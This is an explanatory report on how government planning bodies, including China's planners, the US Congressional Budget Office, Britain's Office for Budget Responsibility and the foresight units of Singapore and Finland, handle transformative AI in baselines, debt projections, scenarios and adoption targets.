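# How Governments' Long-Term Planning Bodies Treat Transformative AI

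## The institutions and the problem AI sets them

A planning body is a public institution whose task is to write plans, projections or scenarios that reach well beyond one term of office. Governments keep them because many public commitments outlast governments. A worker who starts paying into a state pension at 20 may still draw it at 90, and a naval dockyard will be in use decades after the ministers who ordered it have left office. Some planning bodies write national plans, some project debt and pensions, and others, inside ministries or parliaments, study possible futures. They have different readers and make different kinds of statements about the future, and these differences considerably affect what each can do with a technology like AI.

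### National plans and visions

China's five-year plans are the best-known example. Work on the current one began inside the Communist Party, whose Central Committee approved a list of priorities in October 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the national legislature uses this list to draw up a more detailed outline. The legislature adopted the outline on 12 March 2026, according to China Daily's *A graphic overview of China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-30)* (2026).

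China's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, has 62 chapters and a table of 20 indicators. Eight are binding, including the average schooling of the working-age population, which has to rise from 11.3 to 11.7 years by 2030. The other twelve are "anticipatory", including labour productivity, which the planners expect to grow faster than GDP. They also want GDP per head to be double its 2020 level by 2035. Officials evaluate the plan at mid-term and again at the end. If an evaluation shows that the plan needs changing, the State Council (the cabinet) proposes the change, the Central Committee approves it, and the legislature's Standing Committee takes the final vote.

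Other governments write visions, which look further ahead and commit them to less. The UAE Government's *UAE Centennial 2071* covers the five decades after 2021 and aims to make the United Arab Emirates the best country in the world by its centenary. It has four pillars (government, education, a knowledge economy and a cohesive society), and the official description lists aims under each but gives no quantities or interim dates. Almost no technological surprise could prove such a document wrong, so it hardly needs revising. Political change can still end it, as in Malaysia, where the prime minister launched a programme for 2050 in 2017 and the next government dissolved it in 2018, according to the School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021).

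### Fiscal projections

Fiscal bodies' central product is the baseline projection, a single path of growth, population and spending calculated under current law and stated assumptions. US law requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to prepare one regularly, and the office's *CBO Explains the Statutory Foundations of Its Budget Baseline* describes it as a benchmark for lawmakers. The CBO's long-term outlook extends the baseline to cover 30 years in total, currently through 2056, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*.

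Britain's equivalent, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), looks 50 years ahead. It reports on the public finances every year, updates its long-term projections every two years, and gets a formal response from the Treasury. Its latest report, *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), uses a baseline to show where present policy leads, not to predict what will happen. On that baseline, British debt is rising unsustainably by the late 2040s, but the OBR considers it almost certain that some future government would step in.

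Even deciding what counts as "present policy" takes judgement. By law, British income tax thresholds rise with prices by default. If that rule applied for 50 years and earnings grew faster than prices, a full-time worker on the minimum wage would enter the 40 per cent tax band in the late 2060s. The Office for Budget Responsibility therefore assumes that thresholds rise with earnings and shows the legal default separately.

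The trustees of US Social Security, formally Old-Age, Survivors, and Disability Insurance (OASDI), have the longest planning horizon. Their annual report to Congress, the *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), covers 75 years, to 2100, because that is long enough to span the remaining life of virtually everyone now in the scheme. The Trustees use three sets of assumptions. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) gives a best estimate of 1.63 per cent for average annual growth in output per hour over the last 65 of those years, with alternatives of 1.33 and 1.93 per cent. Over 65 years, the low rate multiplies output per hour by about 2.4 and the high rate by about 3.5.

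### Foresight units and futures committees

A foresight unit is a public office that explores several possible futures for decision-makers rather than predicting one. Singapore has one of the most established. According to *Who We Are*, by the Centre for Strategic Futures, futures work there began as an experiment in the Ministry of Defence in the late 1980s and moved to the Prime Minister's Office in 1995, where the government set up the centre in 2009. Its staff train civil servants to anticipate future developments, study trends and strategic surprises, and report their findings to decision-makers. The centre's stated mission sets no time horizon or revision schedule, so staff can take up a subject when it becomes interesting, but no deadline requires them to.

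Foresight bodies typically produce scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures. One might describe a country in which most office work has vanished and the political parties have realigned in response. Officials use scenarios to test policies and usually don't assign them probabilities. They may also list wild cards, which are surprising events with large effects. Fiscal bodies use the word "scenario" more narrowly, for a rerun of the baseline with one or two numbers changed, such as a growth rate raised by 0.3 percentage points.

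Finland does part of this work in parliament, through a Committee for the Future that dates from 1993 and consists of 17 sitting MPs. According to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*, the government must report to parliament on the long-term future at least once a term, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. The committee also chooses subjects of its own. On the government side, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Foresight activities and work on the future* describes foresight as exploring different paths and says explicitly that it is not prediction.

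The Finnish committee's reports carry resolutions with requirements that bind the government for the rest of its term, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments* (2025). This power is unusual for a foresight body, although it lapses after a few years and the committee studies changes that take decades. Lithuania has since set up a committee on the Finnish model, the OECD notes in its survey of foresight bodies.

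### What abrupt AI progress would do to a plan

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its design. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though official definitions vary. Either could come without the other. Systems that fall short of AGI might transform an economy if they were cheap and good at economically important tasks. An AGI that cost more to run than the people it replaced might change little for some years.

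Neither definition covers speed, which is a large part of the problem for planners. The industrial revolution was slow. In the long-run figures that the Office for Budget Responsibility uses, British output per hour shrank slightly between 1761 and 1800, by up to a quarter of a per cent a year. A fiscal body could adjust to a transformation at that pace through successive revisions. It would be harder to adjust to a discontinuity, a change too abrupt or large to be predicted by extending past trends.

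If Britain wrote a 30-year plan today using the official baseline, the plan would rest on reasonable assumptions, all of which fast progress in AI could upset. The baseline assumes that about 61 per cent of people over 16 have jobs throughout and that unemployment stays just above 4 per cent. Output per hour grows by an average of 1.4 per cent a year, doubling in 50 years. Wages and salaries stay at 40 per cent of GDP. Education spending falls from 4.3 per cent of GDP towards 3.4 per cent over the half-century, because there will be fewer children. Defence spending rises to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035.

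AI could reduce tax receipts by shifting national income from wages to profits. The Office for Budget Responsibility calculates that the average tax rate is 46 per cent on wages and 27 per cent on profits, so the Treasury loses about 19 pence for each pound that shifts. If the wage share halved, from 40 to 20 per cent of GDP, while GDP stayed on its baseline path, receipts would fall by nearly 4 per cent of GDP, about what government departments spend on education. This scenario spreads the change over 45 years, but a discontinuity might compress it into ten.

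The other assumptions would fail along with this one, because AI would undermine them all. Software that did much of the work of clerks, lawyers and programmers would raise output per hour and lower employment in the same years. Adults would need retraining, so the education budget might have to grow just when falling pupil numbers seemed to allow savings. Defence planners would have to ask whether the ships and aircraft on order still suited the wars their forces might fight, and 3.5 per cent of GDP could turn out to be far too little, or badly spent. A planner who varies one number at a time will miss most of these effects.

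The timing of a rise in productivity growth matters as much as its size. For illustration, if growth jumped from 1.4 to 5 per cent a year in year 25 of a 30-year plan and stayed there, output per hour at the end would be about 1.2 times what the planners assumed. It would be about 2.4 times if the jump came in year five.

Planners can update a baseline fairly quickly as events change. The American Trustees redo their figures every year, the British every two, and the Chinese have a procedure for amending a plan partway through. These revisions keep the plans current but do less to protect the country, because a government cannot change as quickly the commitments it based on the old baseline, such as pension promises, power grids, and a generation of teachers trained for a particular kind of school.

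### Risk and deep uncertainty

If planners knew the chance of such a jump, they could treat it like a flood or a recession and set money aside in proportion. But people disagree about whether it is a risk of this kind or a case of deep uncertainty, in which no one can know the probability.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the probabilities, on the model of how things work, or on how to value outcomes. Parents face it when they choose a school for their four-year-old with an eye to the work she will do in the 2050s. Advisers disagree about the odds that a given occupation will survive and about what drives demand for it, and the parents may disagree with each other about whether a good career means money, security or something else. When the same parents insure their house against fire, they face a risk instead, because insurers can work out from records of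 many thousands of houses how often one burns, and nobody disputes that a fire is bad. More data on today's jobs would help the parents a little, but it would not reduce the choice of school to a risk of that kind.

The economics of AI has at least the first two of these marks. The Office for Budget Responsibility calls the effect on growth extremely uncertain and finds a very wide range of estimates in the literature. On wages, it relies on a framework from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI can replace workers, make them more productive or create new tasks for them. Replacing workers lowers labour's share of income, making them more productive could raise or lower it, and creating new tasks raises it where those tasks need many people. Economists who weigh these effects differently disagree about the direction of the change as well as its size. Citizens with different values would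 also disagree about whether it is good for a country to need few people to work.

### The cost of preparing for a change that does not come

It would still be risky for a government to plan as though transformation were certain. China's planners, for example, expect to raise the number of registered nurses from 4.3 to 5.1 per thousand people by 2030. If a government dropped such a goal because it was counting on medical AI, and medical AI fell short, it would not have enough nurses until it could train more.

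Public debt is one example. The Office for Budget Responsibility calculates that, to end the half-century with debt no higher than 95 per cent of GDP, Britain would have to improve its budget balance by 3.8 per cent of GDP from 2031 onwards, or by 8 per cent if it waited until the early 2050s. A chancellor who expects AI to lift growth has a reason to wait. If the boom does not arrive, a successor will face an adjustment about twice as large. If the chancellor acts early and the boom does arrive, taxpayers will have borne two decades of perhaps unnecessary austerity. Analysts call such a loss regret, meaning how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future would have done. Either choice could lead to regret, and without agreed probabilities there is no uncontroversial way to combine it across possible futures.

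Planners and their advisers treat the possibility of transformative AI in five ways. Fiscal bodies mostly assume AI will fit the existing economic trend, as one more influence on a growth rate that moves by tenths of a percentage point. Writers of national plans tend to make AI a goal and ask how to get more of it sooner. Foresight units include rapid AI progress as one of several scenarios and ask ministers how their policies would fare in each. Some advisers would prepare for AGI first because, they argue, its arrival would outweigh everything else in the plan. Others would stop relying on forecasts and look for robust policies, which do acceptably well across many futures even if they aren't the best in any of them.

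## Keeping AI within the economic trend

Fiscal bodies treat AI like most other influences on growth. They estimate how much it will add to productivity each year and include that number in their projections. The current estimate for the United States is 0.1 percentage points a year. This is much less than AI companies promise, for good reasons, some of which would hold even if the companies were right.

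### Where AI enters a baseline

A long-run baseline begins with a count of people. Economists project the population, estimate how many of its members will work, and then estimate how much equipment, software and building space those workers will have. The last ingredient is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning how much a given quantity of labour and capital can produce. The CBO (2025) combines the three in a growth model of the kind Robert Solow devised in the 1950s. In simplified form:

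growth of output = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

This gives potential output, the most the economy can sustain. A second model, which allows for booms and recessions, gives actual output. Staff then apply tax and benefit rules to the resulting incomes and add each year's borrowing to the debt.

AI could change every term in that formula, including the shares, but in the official projections it mainly changes the first term. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook: 2026 to 2036*, the CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more businesses adopt generative AI, while an ageing population holds back the supply of labour. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the forecast includes a 0.1 percentage point boost from AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the cumulative effect is 1 per cent higher output in 2036,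 which is consistent with an extra 0.1 points a year for ten years.

The agency had been less definite 14 months earlier, in December 2024, when it published its first report on AI. The House Budget Committee (2024), which had requested the report, quoted the agency as believing that AI could transform society as earlier technological advances had. The CBO (2024) described how AI might affect growth, employment, wages and the distribution of income, and through them the federal budget. It was uncertain about the direction of the budget effects as well as their size and timing. The 0.1-point estimate quantifies the effect on growth, which is the easiest of these effects to include in a Solow model.

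Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility assumes a somewhat larger effect from AI. Its central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, though it has also considered effects below 0.1 points and as high as 0.8. In its 50-year baseline, growth in total factor productivity rises from 0.8 to 1 per cent a year over ten years, partly because of AI and partly because the drag from Brexit fades. Investment by firms and government raises growth in output per hour to 1.5 per cent in the long run.

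The US Social Security trustees' range for productivity growth leaves little room for a large AI effect. If AI added 0.8 percentage points a year, the top of the British range, to their central assumption for all 65 years, output per hour would grow to about 4.8 times its starting level. Under the trustees' most optimistic assumption, it would grow to 3.5 times that level.

### The case for a small number

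Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known argument for expecting gradual effects in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adoption by people and firms. Adoption can be much slower than invention because firms have to redesign jobs, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Electricity is one of their precedents. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little, and the big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal, but over decades.

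A second argument is that it may take a stream of major inventions just to keep growth on trend, and AI may simply be the next one. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) cites work by the economist Charles Jones showing that US output per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, although major technologies arrived only now and then. That trend already includes the gains from electricity, the car and the computer. A forecaster who adds AI on top of it assumes that everything else will contribute as much as it used to. On this view, even adding 0.1 points for AI could be too generous.

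The US productivity figures to early 2026 don't contradict this. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Phil Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a San Francisco Federal Reserve measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. Luck reports that it grew by just 0.07 per cent over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. That is weak evidence about the 2040s, since productivity statistics record what firms have already adopted. Still, a fiscal body that had included an AI boom in its 2025 figures would so far have little evidence to support it.

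The CBO also serves as a check on optimistic government forecasts. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) forecasts real GDP growth of 3.0 per cent a year over the 11-year budget window. *CBO's Current View of the Economy From 2026 to 2028* (2026) forecasts 1.8 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. If both rates lasted ten years, the White House's rate would produce an economy about 12 per cent larger. AI need not account for all of that gap, but it matters politically. Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) reports that an expected productivity boost from AI is central to the administration's case for lower interest rates. Governments like forecasts that let them spend more or tax less. If the CBO adopted such a forecast, Congress could commit the proceeds of a boom that had not yet happened.

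Comparability is another reason to keep the baseline stable. The CBO estimates a bill's cost by projecting how the budget would differ from the baseline if the bill passed, so two bills considered a year apart are easier to compare if the baseline hasn't changed much in between. A stable baseline also makes it easier to explain why the outlook has changed. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the CBO raised its projection of total deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $1.4 trillion. It could tell Congress that the 2025 tax and spending law had added $4.7 trillion, that action on immigration had added $0.5 trillion, and that tariffs had taken off $3.0 trillion. Congress would have found this explanation much harder to follow if the agency had also doubled or halved its growth forecast in response to the latest AI models.

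The arguments from neutrality and comparability concern the purpose of a baseline, so they would justify an uneventful central path even in a country whose economists expected AI to transform the economy. They do not justify leaving other possibilities out of the rest of the report.

The argument from slow adoption depends on AI spreading slowly, and sceptics pointed out that hundreds of millions of people had taken up chatbots within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the argument in reply, saying that trying a tool is different from reorganising work around it, which seems right. A harder objection is that AI might do some of the reorganising. People had to redesign factories for electric motors around 1900, but a firm can already use software agents to rewrite the programs that prevent it from using more agents. Regulators, customers and courts would still limit the pace of change,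 though perhaps not to that of the 1900s.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote jointly with forecasters who think superhuman AI could come within years. The two camps agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that a strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Slow diffusion is therefore a good guide to a world without strong AGI, but planners who use a 50-year baseline have to cover decades in which nobody knows whether strong AGI will exist.

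### What growth does to debt

Fiscal bodies care about the growth rate largely because of its effect on debt. The basic relationship fits on one line:

next year's debt ratio = this year's debt ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

The debt ratio is debt as a percentage of GDP, r is the interest rate on the debt, and g is the growth rate of the economy. The primary deficit is what the government borrows in a year before paying interest, also as a percentage of GDP. Interest raises the debt ratio by adding to the debt, while growth lowers it by increasing GDP.

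In an invented example, a country owes 101 per cent of GDP and runs a primary deficit of 2 per cent of GDP. After inflation, it pays 2 per cent interest and its economy grows by 1.7 per cent a year. After one year its debt-to-GDP ratio is 101 × 1.02 / 1.017 + 2, or about 103.3 per cent. After 30 years it is about 173 per cent.

If AI raises growth by 0.1 points, to 1.8 per cent, the debt ratio after 30 years is about 169. A boost of the size the CBO assumes therefore has almost no effect on the debt, even if it lasts 30 years rather than the decade the published figure covers. If growth is a full point higher, at 2.7 per cent, the ratio ends near 137. But if the interest rate also rises by one point, to 3 per cent, the ratio ends near 173 again. For a given primary deficit, the ratio depends almost entirely on the gap between r and g.

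Faster economic growth is likely to raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer later tend to save less now and firms that see profitable investments want to borrow more. Dynan and colleagues report that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects an increase in total factor productivity growth to raise interest rates by roughly the same amount. They add that an AI boom might attract foreign capital, which would hold rates down, or might require so much spending on computing and power stations that rates rose further. The Office for Budget Responsibility keeps interest rates fixed when it varies productivity, so its results make growth look better for the public finances than the CBO's method would.

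The equation's other weakness is the primary deficit, which the example holds at 2 per cent of GDP whatever happens to the economy. A real primary deficit depends on who has a job and what kind of income people earn. Suppose the invented country loses revenue at the rate Britain does in the scenario where the wage share halves, nearly 4 per cent of GDP over 45 years. Its primary deficit then widens by a little over 0.08 per cent of GDP a year and reaches about 4.5 per cent in year 30. With growth at 2.7 per cent and interest still at 2 per cent, debt ends near 173 per cent of GDP, so the lost tax on wages cancels the benefit of an extra percentage point of growth.

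That calculation uses British tax rates, which a government would presumably change if its revenue fell for 30 years. It also leaves out unemployment. People who lose their jobs stop paying tax on their earnings and start to draw benefits, some never return to their old pay, and the government may have to pay for retraining. None of this appears in g. An economy can grow quickly while a large minority of its people do badly, and a forecaster who enters AI as a faster growth rate is assuming, probably unintentionally, that this will not happen.

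### Four scenarios for American debt

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner add some of these effects to the CBO's long-term baseline, beyond the AI effects it already includes. In that baseline, federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 175 per cent three decades later, and TFP in the main business sector grows by 1.1 per cent a year. Their paper draws largely on material from the CBO, which Elmendorf ran from 2009 to 2015. They attach no probabilities to their scenarios because they consider it exceedingly difficult to do so.

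| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years (baseline: 175% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to present income | 136% |
| 2. Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 126% |
| 3. Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 126% |
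| 4. Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 126% |

In the first scenario, the business sector makes up about three quarters of the economy, so 0.5 percentage points of extra TFP growth directly adds about 0.38 points to GDP growth. Firms also respond by investing more. After 30 years, GDP is 16 per cent higher than in the baseline, and debt is lower by 39 percentage points of GDP.

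This seems to clash with the invented example, where growth had no effect once interest rates had risen to match. Public spending explains the difference. Of the 39 points, Dynan and colleagues attribute 30 to non-interest spending falling as a share of GDP, two to higher revenue, and seven to the combined effect of higher GDP and higher interest rates on existing debt. Spending grows more slowly than GDP because of the rules and conventions in the projection. For example, new retirees' Social Security benefits rise with wages, but those of people already retired rise only with prices. The spending that Congress votes each year shrinks from 6.1 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 per cent in 2056.

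Congress might not let that happen. Over the past six decades, neither federal revenue nor the civilian spending that Congress votes on has shown a trend relative to GDP, and defence spending has shown none for three decades. People in rich countries want better roads, and their governments have to pay soldiers and teachers wages that keep up with everyone else's. The paper therefore warns that the fiscal gain could be at least partly illusory.

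The British figures support that warning. In the Office for Budget Responsibility's higher productivity scenario, TFP grows 0.3 percentage points a year faster, which lowers debt in 2075-76 by about 120 per cent of GDP from a baseline of 300 per cent. The reduction is small if spending before interest instead keeps its share of GDP, as it broadly has for 50 years. So in both countries, much of AI's apparent benefit to the public finances comes from assuming that the state will shrink relative to the economy.

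In the second scenario, all the extra income goes to the top fifth of households, and debt falls by 49 points instead of 39. These households pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9 per cent, against 20.6 per cent for all households, so the Treasury collects more from each extra dollar. Measured by the debt ratio, fiscal health improves more even though four fifths of the population gain nothing.

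In the third scenario, about three million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. By comparison, the United States lost between 1.5 and 2 million manufacturing jobs to the "China shock" from 2000 to 2007. Dynan and colleagues assume that those still in work make up the lost labour, perhaps through longer hours, so GDP and debt follow the same path as in the second scenario. They leave out the extra means-tested benefits that people without work would claim, so the debt figure is probably a little too low.

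In the fourth scenario, unemployment rises by two percentage points, labour force participation falls by four, and GDP after 30 years is 35 per cent above the baseline. The boost to growth is twice as large, yet debt falls by the same 49 points, because all the new income goes to capital, which the paper estimates is taxed at about 15 per cent. New investments that only just cover their cost face a rate of about 10 per cent, while income from existing assets and unusually high profits faces about 28 per cent. An even mix gives 19 per cent, and an allowance for evasion lowers it to 15. If the same income went to both workers and owners in the top fifth, who pay 25.9 per cent on average, debt would fall by 94 points to about 81 per cent of GDP, which is lower than today.

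So in this scenario, how the United States taxes capital affects its debt about as much as the second half-point of productivity growth does. A baseline that changes only the growth rate cannot capture this effect.

All four results assume that Congress does not change policy, which is hard to believe in the last two. Responding could be very expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a universal payment of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

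### Whether the single path misleads

A baseline without a range for AI probably does little harm to the people who use it most. Members of Congress who want to know what a tax cut would cost need a shared point of comparison. The baseline's main conclusion, that debt is on course to rise substantially, also holds in most of the AI scenarios anyone has worked out. Debt of 126 or 136 per cent of GDP is still well above today's 101. Neither country's figures give a finance minister much reason to hope that AI will remove the need for hard choices.

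The central path can mislead readers who take it as a guide to what AI might do. The CBO says it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, but even an accurate middle estimate can leave out the extremes. Suppose, for illustration, that growth has a 90 per cent chance of being 1.8 per cent a year and a 10 per cent chance of being 5 per cent. The middle outcome is 1.8 per cent, just as it would be without the second possibility. A forecaster could therefore become much more worried about transformative AI without changing the baseline.

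Fiscal bodies publish alternatives to their baselines, but these cover AI poorly. In April 2026 the CBO (2026) tested how sensitive the budget was to the economy, using four scenarios that all made deficits larger. The largest increase was $379 billion on a ten-year total of $24.4 trillion, or about 1.6 per cent. The agency has also published long-run results, used by Dynan and colleagues, for a moderate boom in which TFP growth is half a percentage point higher. Readers would still have to work out its effects on jobs and wages separately.

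The British report covers AI in more detail but has a similar gap. In its higher productivity scenario, the Office for Budget Responsibility assumes that output per hour grows about 0.4 percentage points a year faster than in the baseline. Its most optimistic figure for AI is 0.6 points above its central estimate, so if that effect persisted, AI alone would push growth above the higher productivity scenario. Growth in that scenario is also not high by historical standards, averaging about 1.8 per cent a year, compared with 3.75 per cent in Britain between 1946 and 1973.

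Its separate scenario for AI and wages has the opposite limitation, because it keeps GDP on the baseline path. The office therefore models what happens if AI makes Britain richer, or if it moves income from workers to owners, but not if it does both. The office also estimates that AI could replace the work of about 10 per cent of the labour force within ten years, while its baseline keeps unemployment just above 4 per cent for half a century. These can be consistent, because people whose tasks disappear often find other work, as they did when computers arrived. But the baseline depends on this happening again, which matters for anyone using it to plan training or unemployment benefits.

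Even the fourth American scenario falls far short of transformative AI. It adds about one percentage point a year to GDP growth and, over 30 years, cuts the number of workers by 6 per cent. Modelling an economy in which machines could do most jobs would require different assumptions about wages, taxes and interest rates, and economists don't agree on what those should be.

This is a reason to publish, alongside the baseline, a few scenarios in which growth, interest rates, employment and the wage share move together, but not to put a boom in the baseline itself. Fiscal officials already make similar choices when they decide which risks to test, though some may worry that choosing these scenarios would draw them into politics. Three outside economists produced the American version largely from numbers the CBO had already published.

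## Making AI a goal of the national plan

Fiscal bodies estimate how much AI will add to growth. Planners in China and Singapore think this depends partly on what they do, so they set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI and direct money, land and training towards meeting them. They plan much less for the possibility that AI will improve far faster than they expect.

### China's adoption targets

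China's main AI targets date from August 2025, about seven months before the legislature adopted the five-year plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, set them in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI Plus" policy. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, and for China to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

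The devices include AI phones, connected cars and robots. Agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The policy doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. A pensioner's new phone might count towards it, and so might a factory that uses agents for purchasing, but only the factory's use of AI changes how many workers are needed. China could therefore reach 90 per cent with almost no effect on its labour market, and it could also lose millions of office jobs while missing the target.

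The five-year plan builds on this policy and mentions AGI. It encourages work on AI agents, robots and swarms of cooperating machines while "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's translation). Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) translates the same phrase in the draft as "artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

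The phrase takes up half a sentence in a section on algorithms, with no definition, date or budget. The same chapter provides for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A government would want such clusters whether it was racing to build AGI or simply expected hundreds of millions of people to use chatbots every day, so the text is weak evidence of either intention.

China's planners describe AI in dramatic terms but plan for modest changes. They expect "revolutionary advances in productivity", yet they want the core digital industries to grow only from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent of GDP by 2030. They also expect urban unemployment to stay below 5.5 per cent throughout, which assumes that AI will leave the job market roughly as it is.

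Demography explains some of this confidence. RANE's *China Plans to Stabilize Employment in an Age of Change* (2026) puts the country's working population at 851 million in 2025, down 0.8 per cent in a year. The plan's own indicators imply a similar fall of about 1 per cent, since GDP grew by 5 per cent in 2025 and output per worker by 6.1 per cent.

Automation can look like a remedy for China's shrinking workforce. If the decline continued at 0.8 per cent a year, China would have about 34 million fewer workers after five years and 66 million fewer after ten. AI could take over that much work without raising overall unemployment. The planners want to use robots where labour is short or the work is dangerous. They are also gradually raising the retirement age and trying to stabilise the number of births, which is consistent with expecting to need people for a long time.

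This reasoning depends on AI spreading slowly. If AI replaced a tenth of China's labour within ten years, the share that the Office for Budget Responsibility considers possible in Britain, it would do the work of about 85 million people. Demographic decline would offset most of that by removing 66 million workers over the same period. If AI replaced the same share in three years, the decline would offset only about 20 million. The workers who retire may also have different skills from those AI displaces. A bricklayer's retirement doesn't create an opening for a graduate who can't find a first office job because AI agents now do that work.

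### Singapore's plan to deploy AI

Singapore has the narrower aim of being very good at using AI that others may have built. The government updated its National AI Strategy in May 2026, three months after setting up a National AI Council under the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The council leads "AI Missions" in advanced manufacturing, finance, healthcare and connectivity (ports, airports and transport), which together produce about 40 per cent of GDP. Over three years, officials also want to help 10,000 firms move from trying AI to using it in their operations, and to teach 100,000 workers outside the technology sector to combine AI with their expertise.

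A separate Economic Strategy Review, which began in August 2025, reached similar conclusions after consulting more than 7,700 people. TechNode Global reports that Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong compared AI to electricity and the internet when he presented the recommendations. He said that Singapore did not need to build the biggest models, because its advantage lay in developing, testing and deploying AI that solves practical problems. He also acknowledged that AI would disrupt industries and jobs.

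Singapore's experience so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between trying a tool and reorganising work around it. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.2 to 14.5 per cent among small and medium-sized firms and from 44 to 62.5 per cent among larger ones. But the government cites survey evidence that most businesses adopting AI are still experimenting and that relatively few have seen returns across the whole company.

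Officials sensibly concluded from this that they should redesign whole organisations around AI instead of adding isolated uses, and they will fund firms to redesign jobs. But if they succeed, they will also remove much of the delay that currently gives workers time to adjust.

The updated strategy does not mention AGI, but it notes that agents can plan and carry out tasks with growing autonomy, and it raises concerns about "K-shaped" outcomes, in which a few firms, workers and countries pull far ahead of the rest. The Economic Strategy Review committees expect economic shocks to become more frequent, mainly because the world economy is fragmenting, and treat resilience as a national capability. Resilience would also help in an abrupt AI transition, though neither the strategy nor the committees describe one.

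### Longer visions, and how the plans compare

The longer visions contain even less about AI. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030, published in 2016, has numerical targets that AI could disrupt, unlike the United Arab Emirates' plan for 2071. One of its original goals was to cut unemployment from 11.6 to 7 per cent by 2030. A government that misses a goal like that has to explain why, which gives it some reason to watch how AI affects jobs.

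| Plan | AGI or abrupt change | Jobs and population | Branch for faster or slower AI | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: five-year plan to 2030 | Mentions "general AI", undated | Urban unemployment below 5.5%; ageing population and few births | None in the chapters on AI, jobs and implementation | Annual plans; mid-term and final evaluations |
| China: AI Plus, to 2035 | No AGI; "revolutionary leaps" in production | AI to create jobs and fill shortages; no totals | None | No date given |
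| Singapore: AI strategy, 2026 update | No AGI; warns of "K-shaped" outcomes | Some workers at risk; labour shortages in some sectors; no totals | None | No fixed date; versions in 2019, 2023 and 2026 |
| UAE: Centennial 2071 | No | No figures | Not established | Not established |
| Saudi Arabia: Vision 2030 | No | Unemployment to fall to 7% (2016 goal) | Not established | Not established |

A branch would be a set of instructions for a different future, such as what to do about university places if AI agents can do most junior office work by 2028. The Chinese and Singaporean planners have each written one path and rely on revising it.

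### The case for planning without predicting

Planners can reply that their targets are meant to coordinate investment, not to forecast. Imagine a province that could support a large computing centre. The grid company won't build a power line until it knows the centre is coming, the centre's owner wants to see power and customers first, and the local college won't train technicians for jobs that don't exist. Each would go ahead if it expected the others to. A government that announces a target and backs it with money can give them that shared expectation. On this view, the 90 per cent target succeeds if the power line, the computing centre and the technicians arrive at about the same time, even if the figure was a poor guess in 2025.

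China's planning system is designed to put national goals into effect. Projects listed in the five-year plan get central funds first, faster approvals and guaranteed land. Provincial governments must submit their own plans to national officials, who check that they fit the national one. National targets therefore reappear in local plans. In July 2026 the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeated the national goal of over 90 per cent adoption by 2030 and added a local one, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan.

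Singapore's government relies more on attracting foreign companies and researchers. It publishes hard problems in the four mission sectors to draw them in, and hopes their work will then improve local data and models and attract more companies. Officials call this cycle a flywheel.

The planners also argue that short plans inside a long vision allow correction. China's goals for 2035 stay fixed, while the five-year plan and the annual plans within it can change. The planners set no GDP growth target for 2026 to 2030 and will instead choose one each year based on conditions. They also intend to keep adjusting their list of "industries of the future" and to explore several technical routes at once, which protects them somewhat against backing the wrong kind of AI.

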